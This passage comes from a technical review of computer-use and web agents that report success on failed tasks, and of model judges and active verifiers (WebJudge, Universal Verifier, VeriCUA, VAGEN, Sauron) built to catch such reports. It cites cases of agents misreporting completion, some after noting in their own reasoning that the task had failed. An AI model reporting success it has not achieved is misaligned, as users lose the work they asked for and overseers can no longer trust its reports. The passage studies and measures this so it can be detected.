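Even this narrower range includes some cases that aren't false statements, because an agent can issue a bare completion action without claiming success. The classifier searches the agent's final reasoning for words such as "saved", "submitted" or "confirmed", and it found at least one in 82% of the text agents' belief failures. This search is crude, since it would match "The form could not be saved" but miss "I have completed this task". Yin and colleagues treat only the combined count of belief failures as robust.

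Some reports of completion are arguably true even though the state check fails them. In one task, four cables tie for the lowest price but the check accepts only the original one, so an agent that chose another and reported adding the cheapest item would fail. In another task, Opus 4.7 had to order the best-value five-star kitchen or home product in a price range. It bought one of several near-identical decoys, all rated 5.0, and described it as the highest-rated.

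The researchers also picked the faults to make tasks harder. Well over half are near-duplicate items, forged success and outdated responses. Real servers do lose requests and return stale data, but presumably less often. The range therefore shows how agents behave when a site misleads them and is not an estimate for ordinary online shopping. The models are out of date too, since Opus 4.7 came out in April 2026 and stronger ones have followed.

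### Counts without added faults

Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, measured false reports on 361 of OSWorld's desktop tasks. Their agent, a system built on the model Qwen3.7-Plus, fully solved 290 of them. Of the 71 failures, 64 ended with a claim of success, six ran out of steps, and a content filter stopped one. The agent could have ended a run by declaring failure, but in about 9,100 calls to the model it never did. (A separate stage at the start did refuse 20 of 27 impossible tasks.)

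The same agent's success claims were right 267 times out of 331, or 81%. On the same tasks, only 45% of the success claims made by a much weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, were right. Both agents tended to claim success when they failed, but the stronger one failed less often. A model's success claims can therefore become more reliable without the model getting better at recognising its own failures.

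OSWorld gives partial credit, but Kumar and colleagues count any score below 0.99 as a failure, so some of the 64 false claims may be about tasks that were nearly complete.

*Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026) found a similar pattern in a system that divides a job among several GUI agents. Of its 125 failed tasks, 111 ended with a report of success. The paper calls the other 14 "honest terminations", but these include runs that exhausted their budget, which is not the same as reporting failure.

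More recent models have less coverage. For GUI agents, the main figure is the 41% of GPT-5.6-luna's declarations that the event log on the Russian mock sites failed to confirm with one harness. Outside GUI work, *CodeActionBench* (2026) tested agents that control robots by writing code. It required them to state explicitly whether they had succeeded, which avoids the problem of the bare "done". The counts in this table follow from its percentages:

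| Source | Agent | Failed runs that ended in a success claim | Success claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Qwen3.7-Plus system, desktop | 64 of 71 (90%) | 64 of 331 (19%) |
| Kumar and colleagues | UI-TARS-1.5-7B, desktop | – | 55% |
| *Beyond Sequential Interaction* | Several GUI agents together | 111 of 125 (89%) | – |
| *CodeActionBench* | Astra, robots | 3 of 20 (15%) | 3 of 57 (5%) |
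| *CodeActionBench* | First Opus system, robots | 13 of 38 (34%) | 13 of 49 (27%) |
| *CodeActionBench* | Second Opus system, robots | 11 of 41 (27%) | 11 of 41 (27%) |

Astra correctly reported failure in 70% of its failed attempts, and the two Opus systems did so in 37% and 29%. The rest of the failed attempts ended without a claim. These rates are much better than those of the GUI agents, but it's hard to say why. The models differ, a robot's failure may be easier to see than a missing database record, and an agent required to fill in a field for success or failure may think about the answer. The 15% for Astra is also quite uncertain because it is based on only 20 failures.

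Agents can also be tested on impossible tasks. In *WindowsWorld* (2026), a benchmark of professional desktop work, the best model on these tasks was GPT-5.2, which succeeded on 25% of them. *WindowsWorld* infers that agents are very prone to hallucinating success. That may be right, but the other 75% is not a rate of false reports, because an agent can also fail an impossible task by trying until it runs out of steps.

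### Mistaken, careless or knowingly false

A false report of success has at least three possible causes. The agent may have seen misleading evidence that the task succeeded. It may have failed to check the result or overlooked a sign of failure. Or it may have concluded that the task had failed and reported success anyway. If the task was to place an order, the order would be missing from the database in all three cases, so checking the database would not distinguish between them.

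*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) calls any claim of success a "lie" if a second grading has proved that the run failed. It also uses the word for specific claims that the saved output contradicts, but adds that this doesn't show the agent knew the claim was false. The second grading is needed because the original grader could have been wrong to give the run a score of zero.

A checker needs the trajectory to tell the three apart. In the return task, the page gave the agent no sign that the return had failed, so the claim of completion looks like a mistake, though an avoidable one. Carelessness also seems common. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) describes agents that went through a plausible series of clicks and immediately declared success without checking the exported file or the saved state. It doesn't report how often this happened.

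One BreakingWeb run falls between the two. Gemini 3.1 Pro had to sell all shares of the worst-performing investment and use the proceeds to buy the best-performing one. The site first returned errors, and the agent sensibly tried another order form. It then received forged responses with the status "pending". At step 22, it reported that it had sold all 92 shares and placed both orders successfully. None of the eight required checks passed. It is unclear whether the agent misunderstood the word "pending" or ignored it.

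In some trajectories, the agent comes closer to knowingly misstating the result. In one of Kumar and colleagues' failed runs, the agent wrote that it should declare the task infeasible, then ended the run with the action for success. In another, it wrote "Wait, I've been going in circles" and then also ended with the success action. In 61 of the 64 false claims, the agent mentioned no obstacle. *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026), which studies agents as users of software services, sorts 21 cases by cause and labels six "read, then ignored." In those six, there was nothing at the target, and the agent reported the task done anyway.

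This still doesn't show an intention to mislead. An agent that writes "I need to try a different approach" may later believe that the new approach worked. Such language appeared in 83% of Kumar and colleagues' failed runs, which were longer, but also in 45% of the successful ones. They found no evidence of strategic deception.

In long runs, an agent may also lose track of a problem it noticed earlier. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, Claude Opus 4.6 created a bill and noticed at step 124 that its date was 19 March instead of 20 March. It called this a partial success and opened the bill to correct it. Forty-one steps later, after several payment operations, its assessment had changed sharply, and it later claimed success on a task that failed verification. The early note shows that the agent once knew about the wrong date, but not that it still took the problem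 into account at the end of the 210-step run.

An agent may report success without believing that it succeeded. Chen and colleagues found that agents in simulated houses often reported success after making no progress. They suggest that the models either misjudged the situation or used the report as a default way to stop, and we can't tell which from behaviour alone. The agent in Kumar and colleagues' study had another way to stop, so the lack of one can't explain its false claims.

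Sometimes the software around the model causes the false completion report. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) describes defects in which an agent program accepts a task as complete without evidence from the state. One browser agent reported saving a file that it had never written.

A more direct way to test whether an agent knew its report was false is to compare the report with what the agent had already seen. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) does this for agents that claim to have reviewed files they never opened. For a web agent that claims to have placed an order, the equivalent would be to check whether it saw a page showing the order as missing, and whether any later page could have led it to believe the order had gone through. If it saw the missing order and no such later page, an honest mistake is less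 likely, although the agent may still have misread the page.

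## How well do models judge completion from recorded screenshots and actions?

The cheapest way to check thousands of recorded runs is to have a model read the recordings. This judge model gets the task and some or all of the trajectory, and labels the run "success" or "failure". The run is over by then, so the judge can't reload a page or open the order history. If the recording doesn't show whether the task was completed, the label is a guess.

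### Three judges

The main designs differ in which parts of the recording they use:

| Judge | Screenshots | Actions | Agent's final message | Requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge (2024) | All, or only the last ones if there are too many | No | Yes | No list |
| WebJudge (2025) | Those that a model rates as relevant to the task | Yes | No | Key points from the task |
| Universal Verifier (2026) | Those most relevant to each criterion | Yes | Yes | Criteria worth points |

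*WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-4V the task, the agent's answer and screenshots from the run, and asked whether the agent had completed it. When GPT-4V received all the screenshots, it agreed with people on 85.3% of runs.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, found that this judge passed too many failed runs, largely because agents' answers contained invented facts. In one case, a user wanted Nissans and Hondas for sale near Kentwood, Michigan, and the agent's answer listed cars in Wisconsin and California. Their own judge, WebJudge, ignores the answer and works in three steps:

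1. A model extracts the key points from the task, such as "blue", "one" and "home address".
2. It describes every screenshot and rates its relevance from 1 to 5. Screenshots rated 3 or higher go to the next step.
3. It receives the task, the key points, the selected screenshots and the list of actions, and gives a verdict.

Using o4-mini, WebJudge matched human judgments on 85.7% of runs on live websites, compared with 78.7% for WebVoyager's judge. WebJudge is strict about method, though. It is instructed to fail an agent that types all the requirements into the search box instead of using the site's filters, because a search can't guarantee that every result meets them.

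### How the Universal Verifier works

Microsoft's Universal Verifier, which Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, does much more work per run. For a typical run with 47 screenshots, it made 65 calls to a model. Simplified, it goes through these steps:

1. Write the criteria from the task alone, before seeing the run. For the mug, they might be to find a blue mug, set the quantity to one, choose the home address and place the order.
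2. Score the criteria using only the agent's text and actions.
3. Rate every screenshot against every criterion, and keep the most relevant few for each.
4. Score the criteria again with these screenshots, which override the agent's text where the two conflict.
5. Search the run for side effects that the user didn't ask for.
6. Give a process score and a separate verdict on the outcome.

An early version of the verifier wrote and scored the criteria in a single call, and tended to write criteria that suited what the agent had done. Early versions also added requirements that weren't in the task. One task was to find a concert on Eventbrite and songs by the performers on Spotify. The criteria also required ticket prices and links, so a good run scored 5 of 9 points and failed. Without the added criteria, it scored 5 of 6 and passed. Rosset and colleagues attribute about half of the verifier's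 gain in agreement with people to better criteria.

Each criterion should also be independent of the others. One agent had to find which member across two boy bands had the longest surname and report his net worth. It picked Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, and lost points for the wrong name but not for then looking up Timberlake's net worth. Some criteria are conditional. If the task is to find the price of a window seat on a direct flight, the price criterion applies only if a direct flight exists.

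Selecting screenshots separately for each criterion helps when the evidence is spread across a run. In a 20-step run, for example, the quantity of mugs may be legible only in the cart at step 9, and the address only at step 14. A judge that looks only at the last five screenshots would miss both.

The two rounds of scoring expose claims that sound plausible in the text but lack support on the screen. One agent, asked to summarise what was known about an image-captioning model, reported a 6.2% improvement on a standard measure, but the abstract on the screen gave 2.8%. The verifier also penalises facts that appear in no screenshot and conclusions from an incomplete search, such as naming the best hockey team in a conference after checking only one of its two divisions.

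The search for side effects covers problems that can't be listed in the criteria in advance. For example, an agent asked to compare shipping costs for a coolant sensor also added it to the shopping cart, which no criterion had forbidden. In the terms used earlier, the criteria cover the obligations, while the search checks for broken invariants.

The process score is the points earned divided by the points available, counting only the criteria that apply. The outcome verdict depends on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. If a login wall stops an agent that has done everything right, its process score can be 100% even though the outcome is a failure.

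A successful outcome doesn't always mean that the requested change happened. For example, when the task is to find the best men's face wash and buy it on Amazon, the criterion requires the agent to reach the point of purchase and stop there. A false claim in the final message can also turn a completed task into a failure, so the verdict combines task completion with the truth of the agent's claims, which this reference treats separately.

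### Agreement with people

Rosset and colleagues tested the three judges on CUAVerifierBench, a collection of runs by Fara-7B, a small web agent. Microsoft experts labelled 140 of the runs. Annotators hired through the company Browserbase labelled another 106, with at least two people per run.

Simple agreement can make a useless judge look good. If 70 of 100 runs failed, a judge that always answers "failure" agrees with people 70% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

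κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance if the people and the judge kept their overall shares of "success" and "failure" but assigned them to runs at random. Suppose people and a judge each pass 30 of 100 runs. Chance agreement is then 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58. If they agree on 79 runs, κ is (0.79 − 0.58) / 0.42 = 0.5. Perfect agreement gives 1, and the judge that always answers "failure" gets 0.

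These are the results for the outcome verdicts (FPR and FNR are the false-positive and false-negative rates):

| Judge and model | FPR, 140 runs | FNR, 140 runs | κ, 140 runs | FPR, 106 runs | FNR, 106 runs | κ, 106 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 0.31 | 60% | 12% | 0.13 |
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 0.43 | 28% | 18% | 0.36 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 0.44 | 40% | 12% | 0.26 |
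| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 0.33 | 26% | 29% | 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 0.64 | 8% | 31% | 0.58 |

The Universal Verifier almost never accepted a failed run in the first set, but it rejected about a third of the successful runs in both sets.

With GPT-5.2, the older judges accepted far fewer failed runs but rejected more successful ones. Their κ rose only modestly, and WebJudge's fell on the first set. Rosset and colleagues conclude that the Universal Verifier's advantage comes from its design, which seems right for overall agreement. With GPT-4o, it reached a κ of 0.53 on the 140 runs, compared with 0.31 for WebVoyager's judge. But it also accepted 36% of the failed runs with that model, so most of the drop in false positives came with the stronger model. Agreement with people was highest when GPT-5.1 scored criteria written by GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.1 was not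 the strictest model. This combination had a κ of 0.74, accepting 12% of failures and rejecting 14% of successes.

### What an acceptance is worth

Someone who uses a judge to filter runs needs to know how many of the accepted runs really succeeded. This share is the judge's precision, and it depends on how often the agent succeeds. If *s* is the share of runs that succeed,

precision = *s*(1 − FNR) / [*s*(1 − FNR) + (1 − *s*)FPR]

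Take 1,000 runs of which 300 succeeded, and the error rates from the 140 runs:

| | WebVoyager's judge, GPT-4o | Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Successes accepted | 228 of 300 | 204 of 300 |
| Failures accepted | 315 of 700 | 7 of 700 |
| Precision | 228 of 543, or 42% | 204 of 211, or 97% |
| Success rate the judge would report | 54% | 21% |

The first judge would be wrong about most of the runs it accepted. If the agent succeeded 80% of the time, the same judge's precision would be 87%, so precision measured on one agent doesn't carry over to another. One judge overestimates the true success rate of 30%, and the other underestimates it.

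The 97% precision is probably too high. The 140 runs contained only about 59 failures, and a verifier that accepted none of them could still have a false-positive rate of around 5%, which would lower the precision to about 85%. The developers also used these runs to improve the verifier over 32 experiments. With the error rates from the other 106 runs, the precision is 79%.

The choice of judge can change an agent's published score considerably. On the WebVoyager benchmark, the original judge passed 90.6% of the runs by an agent built on GPT-5, and the Universal Verifier passed 71.0%. For Fara-7B, the figures were 74.6% and 37.9%. Given the errors each judge tends to make, the true rates are probably between the two judges' figures.

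Error rates from different papers aren't always comparable. *StructAgent* (2026) used a judge modelled on WebJudge and reports 4.7% false positives, meaning seven wrong acceptances out of all 150 runs. The false-positive rate as defined here is a share of failed runs only, so it would be about 9% if half the runs had failed.

### Labels that the verifier influenced

The Browserbase annotators judged each run twice, first without the Universal Verifier's verdict and then after seeing its verdict and reasoning. The table above uses the second set of labels.

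The verifier looks much worse against the first set. It rejected 62% of the runs that people had passed, and κ was 0.39. The published rates imply that people passed about 29 of the 106 runs at first and only about 17 after seeing the verdicts, so the false-negative rates for these runs are based on very few passes.

Many of the changes look like corrections. One agent had to find the cheapest used Porsche 911 that met several conditions, but it missed a cheaper match that was visible in the results. Another found a list of neighbourhood maps but never gave it to the user. But in 31 of the 34 changed outcome judgements, annotators switched from success to failure after the verifier had found a failure, and some may have deferred to it. The second set of labels also biases the comparison towards the verifier, because the annotators never saw the other two judges' reasons.

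Rosset and colleagues say that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, which holds for the second set but not the first. In the second set, the verifier's κ was 0.58, compared with 0.53 between annotators. In the first, it was 0.39, well below the 0.57 between annotators.

### Older and newer tests

Model judges often accept failed runs. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 judges on 1,302 web runs labelled by experts, and none had a precision above 70%. In one run, an agent was supposed to buy a box of cereal but stopped after putting it in the cart, and the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. Judges were even worse at spotting side effects. One based on GPT-4o mini flagged 71% of the runs that had them, but only 7% of its warnings were correct. WebJudge later reached a precision of 82.0% on the same benchmark,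 though it recognised only 47.8% of the successes.

Newer models do better on ordinary runs. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, collected 1,019 runs on websites, Windows, Ubuntu and Android. (An earlier benchmark, *CUARewardBench* (2025), covered only desktop tasks from OSWorld.) They tested 27 models as judges, each with the last five screenshots and the full text of the agent's reasoning and actions. These are some of the results:

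| Judge | FPR, all runs | FNR, all runs | FPR, hard runs | FNR, hard runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11% | 9% | 30% | 30% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12% | 8% | 32% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20% | 3% | 55% | 9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 8% | 27% | 23% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 3% | 83% | 9% |

GPT-5.2 was unusually strict here too, even though this judge is much simpler than the Universal Verifier. This supports the idea that part of the Universal Verifier's low false-positive rate comes from the model.

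The hard subset has 284 runs, mostly ones on which the annotators had disagreed, and 70% of them failed. Claude Opus 4.8 did best with 69.7% accuracy, about what a judge would get by always answering "failure", and the models averaged 52%. The researchers picked these runs for their difficulty, so the error rates don't describe everyday use, but they do show how models judge failed runs that look finished. If 30% of runs succeed, Opus 4.8's precision would be about 78% at its error rates on all runs and about 50% at its error rates on the hard subset.

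In two thirds of the wrong verdicts, judges marked an incomplete task as complete. In one case, the agent never ran the required command "git status", but several judges accepted its account.

Giving judges between one and 16 of the final screenshots made no consistent difference. A majority vote of the three best judges gained only about one percentage point, because judges tend to fail on the same runs. Training helped more: when Sun and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on nearly 100,000 judgements, its false-positive rate fell from 40% to 14%, but its false-negative rate rose from 1% to 13%. Judging all 1,019 runs with it costs about $1.36, compared with $45 for GPT-5.5.

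### Should the judge see the agent's final message?

The case for leaving out the text of the agent's reasoning and actions is that judges treat it as true. When Sun and colleagues removed this text, 22.7% of verdicts changed. Changes to the screenshots affected only 5% to 7%, no more than rerunning the same judge with some randomness. The judges' instructions already included a warning that the history might falsely claim success, so a warning alone doesn't solve the problem.

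But removing the text lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average, so the text helps more often than it misleads. Most of the benefit seems to come from the record of actions, since removing only the reasoning lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the final message. WebJudge beat WebVoyager's judge without using the final message, but WebJudge also had the action history and a better selection of screenshots.

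For some tasks, a judge needs to see the agent's message to the user. If the user asked for the price of a mug, a judge without the message can see that the agent opened the right page but not whether it gave the right price. Without the message, the judge also can't detect false claims in it.

The Universal Verifier reads the agent's message and still accepts few failed runs, which suggests that the message's effect depends on how a judge uses it. It would be sensible for a judge to decide first from the screenshots and actions whether the task was done, then compare the message with them and give a separate verdict on each question. If the agent ordered the right mug for $18 but told the user it cost $16, the verdicts would be "task done" and "report false".

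### When people disagree

All these error rates are measured against human labels, but people often disagree about the same recording. In *OSReward*, three annotators agreed unanimously on 75% of the runs. Senior reviewers settled most of the others, and the researchers discarded about a tenth of the runs because of quality problems. In *AgentRewardBench*, a second annotator agreed with the first on 89.3% of a sample. A Microsoft expert later reviewed 30 runs that *AgentRewardBench* had labelled successful and considered eight of them failures.

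Some of these differences come from the annotation rules. The *OSReward* annotators failed an agent that gave a correct answer without looking it up, though that answer would satisfy many users. Rosset and colleagues tell annotators to forgive small inaccuracies such as rounding $5.95 to $6.

If 10% of the labels were wrong, a perfect judge would score only 90%, and a judge that shared the annotators' mistakes could score higher. The 0.2-point gap between Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on the full *OSReward* set is therefore weak evidence that either is the better judge.

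Annotators also work mostly from the same recordings as the judges, so a misleading page can lead both to the same wrong verdict, which is then counted as correct. Comparing judges with checks of the application's state can reveal such errors. When Sun and colleagues did this on three existing benchmarks, the best judges reached nearly 90% agreement with the checks on phone tasks but much less on desktop tasks. On OSWorld, the judges accepted 20% of the short runs that the benchmark's own checks had marked as failures, and 37% of those longer than 16 steps. Some of these disagreements may come from errors in the checks.

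## Does a verifier do better when it can inspect the application itself?

An active verifier is a model that supplements the recording with evidence it gathers after the run, for example by reading a file, querying a database or opening another page.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the value of this access fairly directly in *AJ-Bench*. They replayed 104 recorded runs of OSWorld's office tasks, each on its own virtual machine, so that a judge could inspect the finished document. The same model judged the runs with and without access to the machine, and people checked the reference labels. The table gives F1 scores, which combine a judge's precision with the share of successes it recognises.

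| Task | GPT-5 mini, no access | GPT-5 mini, access | DeepSeek V3.2, no access | DeepSeek V3.2, access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presentations | 45 | 76 | 58 | 83 |
| Text documents | 48 | 72 | 70 | 79 |
| Spreadsheets | 64 | 82 | 70 | 80 |

GPT-5 mini with access to the application did at least as well as Gemini 3 Pro, a much stronger model, without it. More inspection steps also improved scores, but more reasoning effort didn't reliably help. Some of the gain may come just from seeing the finished document, because the benchmark supplies recordings as sequences of actions.

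### How VeriCUA reaches a verdict

Sun and colleagues built VeriCUA, the verifier that found the extra video clips on the phone. Once the agent has stopped, it works like this:

1. It inspects the application. On a phone, it looks at the installed apps, their folders and the layout of their databases.
2. It writes a list of requirements from the instruction and what it has found, and marks each one as essential or minor. "Take one video" becomes "exactly one new video exists".
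3. It writes checks. Each consists of one or more readings, such as a file, a database query or a new screenshot, and a condition that the result must meet. Where possible, every essential requirement gets two checks that look in different places.
4. The software around the model carries out the readings and labels each one by its source and by whether the state it shows is persistent. If the model cites a reading that never took place, the software rejects the citation.
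5. Fixed rules turn the findings into a verdict of success or failure, or into an abstention.

These are the rules when VeriCUA has access to the machine:

- Asserted evidence, such as the agent's final message, can never establish a requirement.
- One attested reading of persistent state, such as a file or a database record, can confirm a requirement.
- Rejecting a requirement takes two refutations from separate checks.
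- The run succeeds if VeriCUA confirms every essential requirement and fails if it rejects any of them. Otherwise it abstains.

Confirming an agent's claim is easier than rejecting it, which makes sense because a query that finds nothing may have been run on the wrong table. But a single check whose condition is too loose can pass a failed run.

Suppose the mug shop is an app that stores its orders on the phone, and the agent has again ordered two mugs instead of one:

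| Requirement | Findings | Status |
|---|---|---|
| There is one new order | The orders table contains order 1042, which was not there before the run | Confirmed |
| It is for a blue mug | The order record says so | Confirmed |
| The quantity is one | The record says two, and so does the order page on the screen | Rejected |
| It goes to the home address | The agent's message says so, but the record contains only a code that the verifier can't interpret | Unknown |

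The verdict is failure. If the screen had not shown the quantity, VeriCUA would have had only one refutation and would have abstained.

VeriCUA is instructed not to add requirements that the user's request doesn't imply. This prevents it from failing good runs over invented requirements, but it could also miss side effects such as an unwanted newsletter subscription. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a verifier that also looks for side effects by checking in fresh screenshots that protected fields still show the same values.

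### Results on phones and desktops

Sun and colleagues tested VeriCUA on AndroidWorld, OSWorld and ScienceBoard, a benchmark of tasks in scientific desktop software. They compared it with a single-pass judge, which received the instruction and the final screenshot, and with a script that a model wrote for each task and ran once. All three used Gemini 3 Flash. For the false-positive rates, an abstention counts as a failure verdict.

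| Benchmark | Checker | False-positive rate | Runs decided | Accuracy when decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | Single-pass judge | 15.4% | 100% | 78.4% |
| AndroidWorld | Generated script | 16.9% | 100% | 82.4% |
| AndroidWorld | VeriCUA | 7.7% | 82% | 95.1% |
| OSWorld | Single-pass judge | 27.9% | 100% | 73.4% |
| OSWorld | Generated script | 25.9% | 100% | 75.9% |
| OSWorld | VeriCUA | 13.9% | 78% | 88.7% |
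| ScienceBoard | Single-pass judge | 24.8% | 100% | 71.6% |
| ScienceBoard | Generated script | 21.7% | 100% | 76.9% |
| ScienceBoard | VeriCUA | 5.4% | 70% | 91.6% |

VeriCUA accepted the fewest failed runs on all three benchmarks, but it also recognised fewer successes than the script on OSWorld (71% against 78%) and ScienceBoard (60% against 72.5%). With the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, it still had the highest accuracy on AndroidWorld.

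The AndroidWorld sample is small. The published rates imply 74 runs, of which 41 failed. VeriCUA accepted three of the 41 failed runs, which is 7.3% rather than 7.7%. The script's precision and recall imply that it accepted eight of them, or about 20%.

The comparison also favours VeriCUA in two ways. The single-pass judge saw only one frame, far less than most judges in the previous section saw. The script had full access to the device, but its author received neither VeriCUA's inspection of the application nor VeriCUA's record of the starting state. Some of VeriCUA's advantage may therefore come from this extra information rather than from choosing its checks step by step.

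VeriCUA rejected about 80% of the agents' false completion reports, meaning those where the agent reported completion but the benchmark marked the run as failed. It did better than both alternatives on each benchmark. On ScienceBoard, the script rarely rejected a false report. VeriCUA doesn't check the other details of a report, such as a price.

The reference labels come from the benchmarks' own evaluators, which also make mistakes. On OSWorld, about 18 of VeriCUA's 28 false positives were runs that the evaluator had wrongly failed. Correcting those labels would lower VeriCUA's false-positive rate from 13.9% to about 5.5%. The other two checkers were probably also marked wrong for accepting some successful runs, so this correction doesn't show that VeriCUA's lead is larger than the table shows.

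### How to count an abstention

VeriCUA's overall accuracy depends heavily on how one counts its abstentions. Sun and colleagues treat them as verdicts of failure. One could also treat them as errors, in which case the accuracy is the share of runs decided multiplied by the accuracy when decided:

| Benchmark | VeriCUA, abstention = "failure" | VeriCUA, abstention = error | Generated script |
|---|---|---|---|
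| AndroidWorld | 90.5% | 78% | 82.4% |
| OSWorld | 79.5% | 69% | 75.9% |
| ScienceBoard | 86.4% | 64% | 76.9% |

By the stricter count, VeriCUA does worse than the script on all three. The lenient count helps most on ScienceBoard, where the agent succeeded in only 23.7% of runs, so a checker that always answered "failure" would be right 76% of the time.

The appropriate count depends on the use. When successful runs are collected as training examples, abstentions exclude a few good ones but don't let in bad ones. Treating abstentions as failures, however, underestimates an agent's success rate. The published rates imply that VeriCUA left about 79 OSWorld runs undecided, roughly 42 of which were successes.

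Leaving out the abstentions is also a problem, because the undecided runs may be the hard ones. It would be fairer to compare VeriCUA's 88.7% on OSWorld with the other checkers' accuracy on the same runs, rather than on all runs.

When VeriCUA has only a recording and can't resolve a case, it falls back on the verdict of an ordinary single-pass judge, which happened in 23% of the WebArena runs. Anyone using VeriCUA's verdicts would want to know which ones came from that judge.

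### Is it better to read the screen or the stored data?

On AndroidWorld, Sun and colleagues also ran VeriCUA without its code-based checks, so that it could inspect only the interface. It reached a decision on 45% of the runs, compared with 82% when it could also read files and databases. It accepted three failed runs in both cases. With access to files and databases, it recognised 29 of 33 successes, up from 19, and a file or an app's stored data supported every additional correct decision.

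A different verifier, VAGEN, depends more on the interface. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, designed it to start with the cheapest evidence:

1. It looks at the last screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions. The summary leaves out the agent's plans, which may contain mistakes. If the evidence is clear, it stops here.
2. Otherwise it retrieves earlier screenshots that might settle the matter.
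3. If those aren't enough, it looks for hidden state by running commands or operating the application itself.

To check whether an agent bought a book, VAGEN might open the shop's order page and look for the book there. This takes far fewer steps than finding the book and paying for it.

On OSWorld, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both agent and verifier, VAGEN agreed with human judgments on 92.9% of runs. The best judge that used only the recording reached 84.7%, and ProRe, an active verifier that relies mostly on probing the application, reached 87.3%. VAGEN agreed with the benchmark's scripts on only 83.1% of runs. The choice of labels affects its false-positive rate even more. Based on the published figures, that rate was roughly 31% against the scripts and 12% against human judgments.

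Cui and colleagues then removed VAGEN's tools one group at a time. These accuracies use the scripts as labels:

| Tools available | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 83.1% |
| No shell or Python | 82.0% |
| No clicking or typing in the interface | 79.4% |
| No interaction with the machine at all | 78.5% |

For VAGEN, the interface mattered more than code, apparently the opposite of VeriCUA's result. This is probably partly because VeriCUA can read the current screen but can't click. If the app is on its home page when the run ends, that is the only screen VeriCUA can read, while VAGEN can open the settings menu or the order history. The two papers also used different models and devices, and a phone app's database may be easier to query than the contents of a presentation.

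### Checking the agent's claims one at a time

VeriCUA and VAGEN check whether the agent completed the task. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) presents Sauron, a verifier that can also check whether the agent's account is true. Sauron works on personal-assistant tasks in simulated environments, where the agents mostly use tools instead of a graphical interface.

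Sauron separates finding evidence from checking it. An investigator searches the final state and the record of the run, then proposes a claim with a precise location, such as "the saved report gives $1,147 as the Amazon total". A separate verifier retrieves the source from that location. It checks exact values with code and sends claims that need interpretation to a model that sees only the claim and the source. In this example, the account data the agent had retrieved gave $1,832.48, so the saved total was wrong.

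To test Sauron, Sanayei and colleagues built 637 pairs of runs, each with one run containing an inserted fault and one without. Sauron detected 97% of the faults and raised a false alarm on 2% of the clean runs. In one type of fault, which closely resembles BreakingWeb's forged success, the agent's action appears to work but doesn't change the stored data. Sauron separated these runs perfectly from the clean ones. Two other verifiers, both with the full record of the run, flagged the clean runs more often than the faulty ones. One of the two could also inspect the final state, so access to the state is not enough unless the verifier compares it with the record.

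When Sauron could use only the final state, its F1 score fell by 0.15. Removing the separate check of each claim lowered the score by only 0.03 and made Sauron 40% cheaper. Most of its advantage therefore seems to come from the evidence it can reach, and less from the separate check. The researchers wrote the faults themselves, so the results don't show how well Sauron would handle an agent that had learned to mislead it.

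If Sauron can't settle a criterion within its budget, it records the criterion as unmet and marks that evidence is missing, rather than abstaining. This keeps the scoring simple and still lets a reader distinguish an agent's failure from a lack of evidence.

### Checks that look for the wrong thing

An active verifier still depends on a model to decide what to check. VeriCUA's inspection step reduces the risk of querying the wrong place. In one AndroidWorld run, VeriCUA found the requested playback queue in the player's database, while the judge and the script both marked the run as failed.

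A script can also read the right data but apply a condition that the task never imposed. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write checking scripts for 222 tasks, none of them in a graphical interface, and ran the scripts on hidden examples of correct and incorrect solutions. Depending on the model, the scripts rejected 79% to 96% of the incorrect solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of the correct ones. On tasks that depend on the application's state, they accepted 27.7% of correct solutions on average, and much of this low rate came from scripts that rejected every solution.

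In one shopping task, a script used a list of keywords to recognise office items. The list didn't include headphones, so the script counted two items instead of three and rejected all nine correct solutions. Models test their own scripts, but Yin, Chen and colleagues found cases where the test examples shared the script's mistaken assumption.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, try to prevent such errors by telling the model exactly what evidence its script will receive. If no evidence could show whether a requirement holds, the model must declare it unchecked instead of inventing a condition. When the stored state and the agent's record conflict, the state takes precedence. On a set of customer-service tasks, scripts written this way agreed with the official verdicts at a kappa of 0.79. The same model scored between 0.16 and 0.73 in seven general-purpose agent programs, so the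 surrounding procedure mattered a great deal, as it did with Sauron's faults.

### Can the same check be used again?

If a task runs many times, a model could write the check once and reuse it. This is risky because the same instruction can require a different result when the starting data change. *AgentProofBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this on copies of the project tracker Linear, Slack, the file store Box and a calendar. Two DeepSeek models each wrote 96 programs for 48 tasks. The researchers then changed the starting data but not the instruction.

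| Programs that passed every test | DeepSeek Flash | DeepSeek Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original starting state | 89 of 96 | 83 of 96 |
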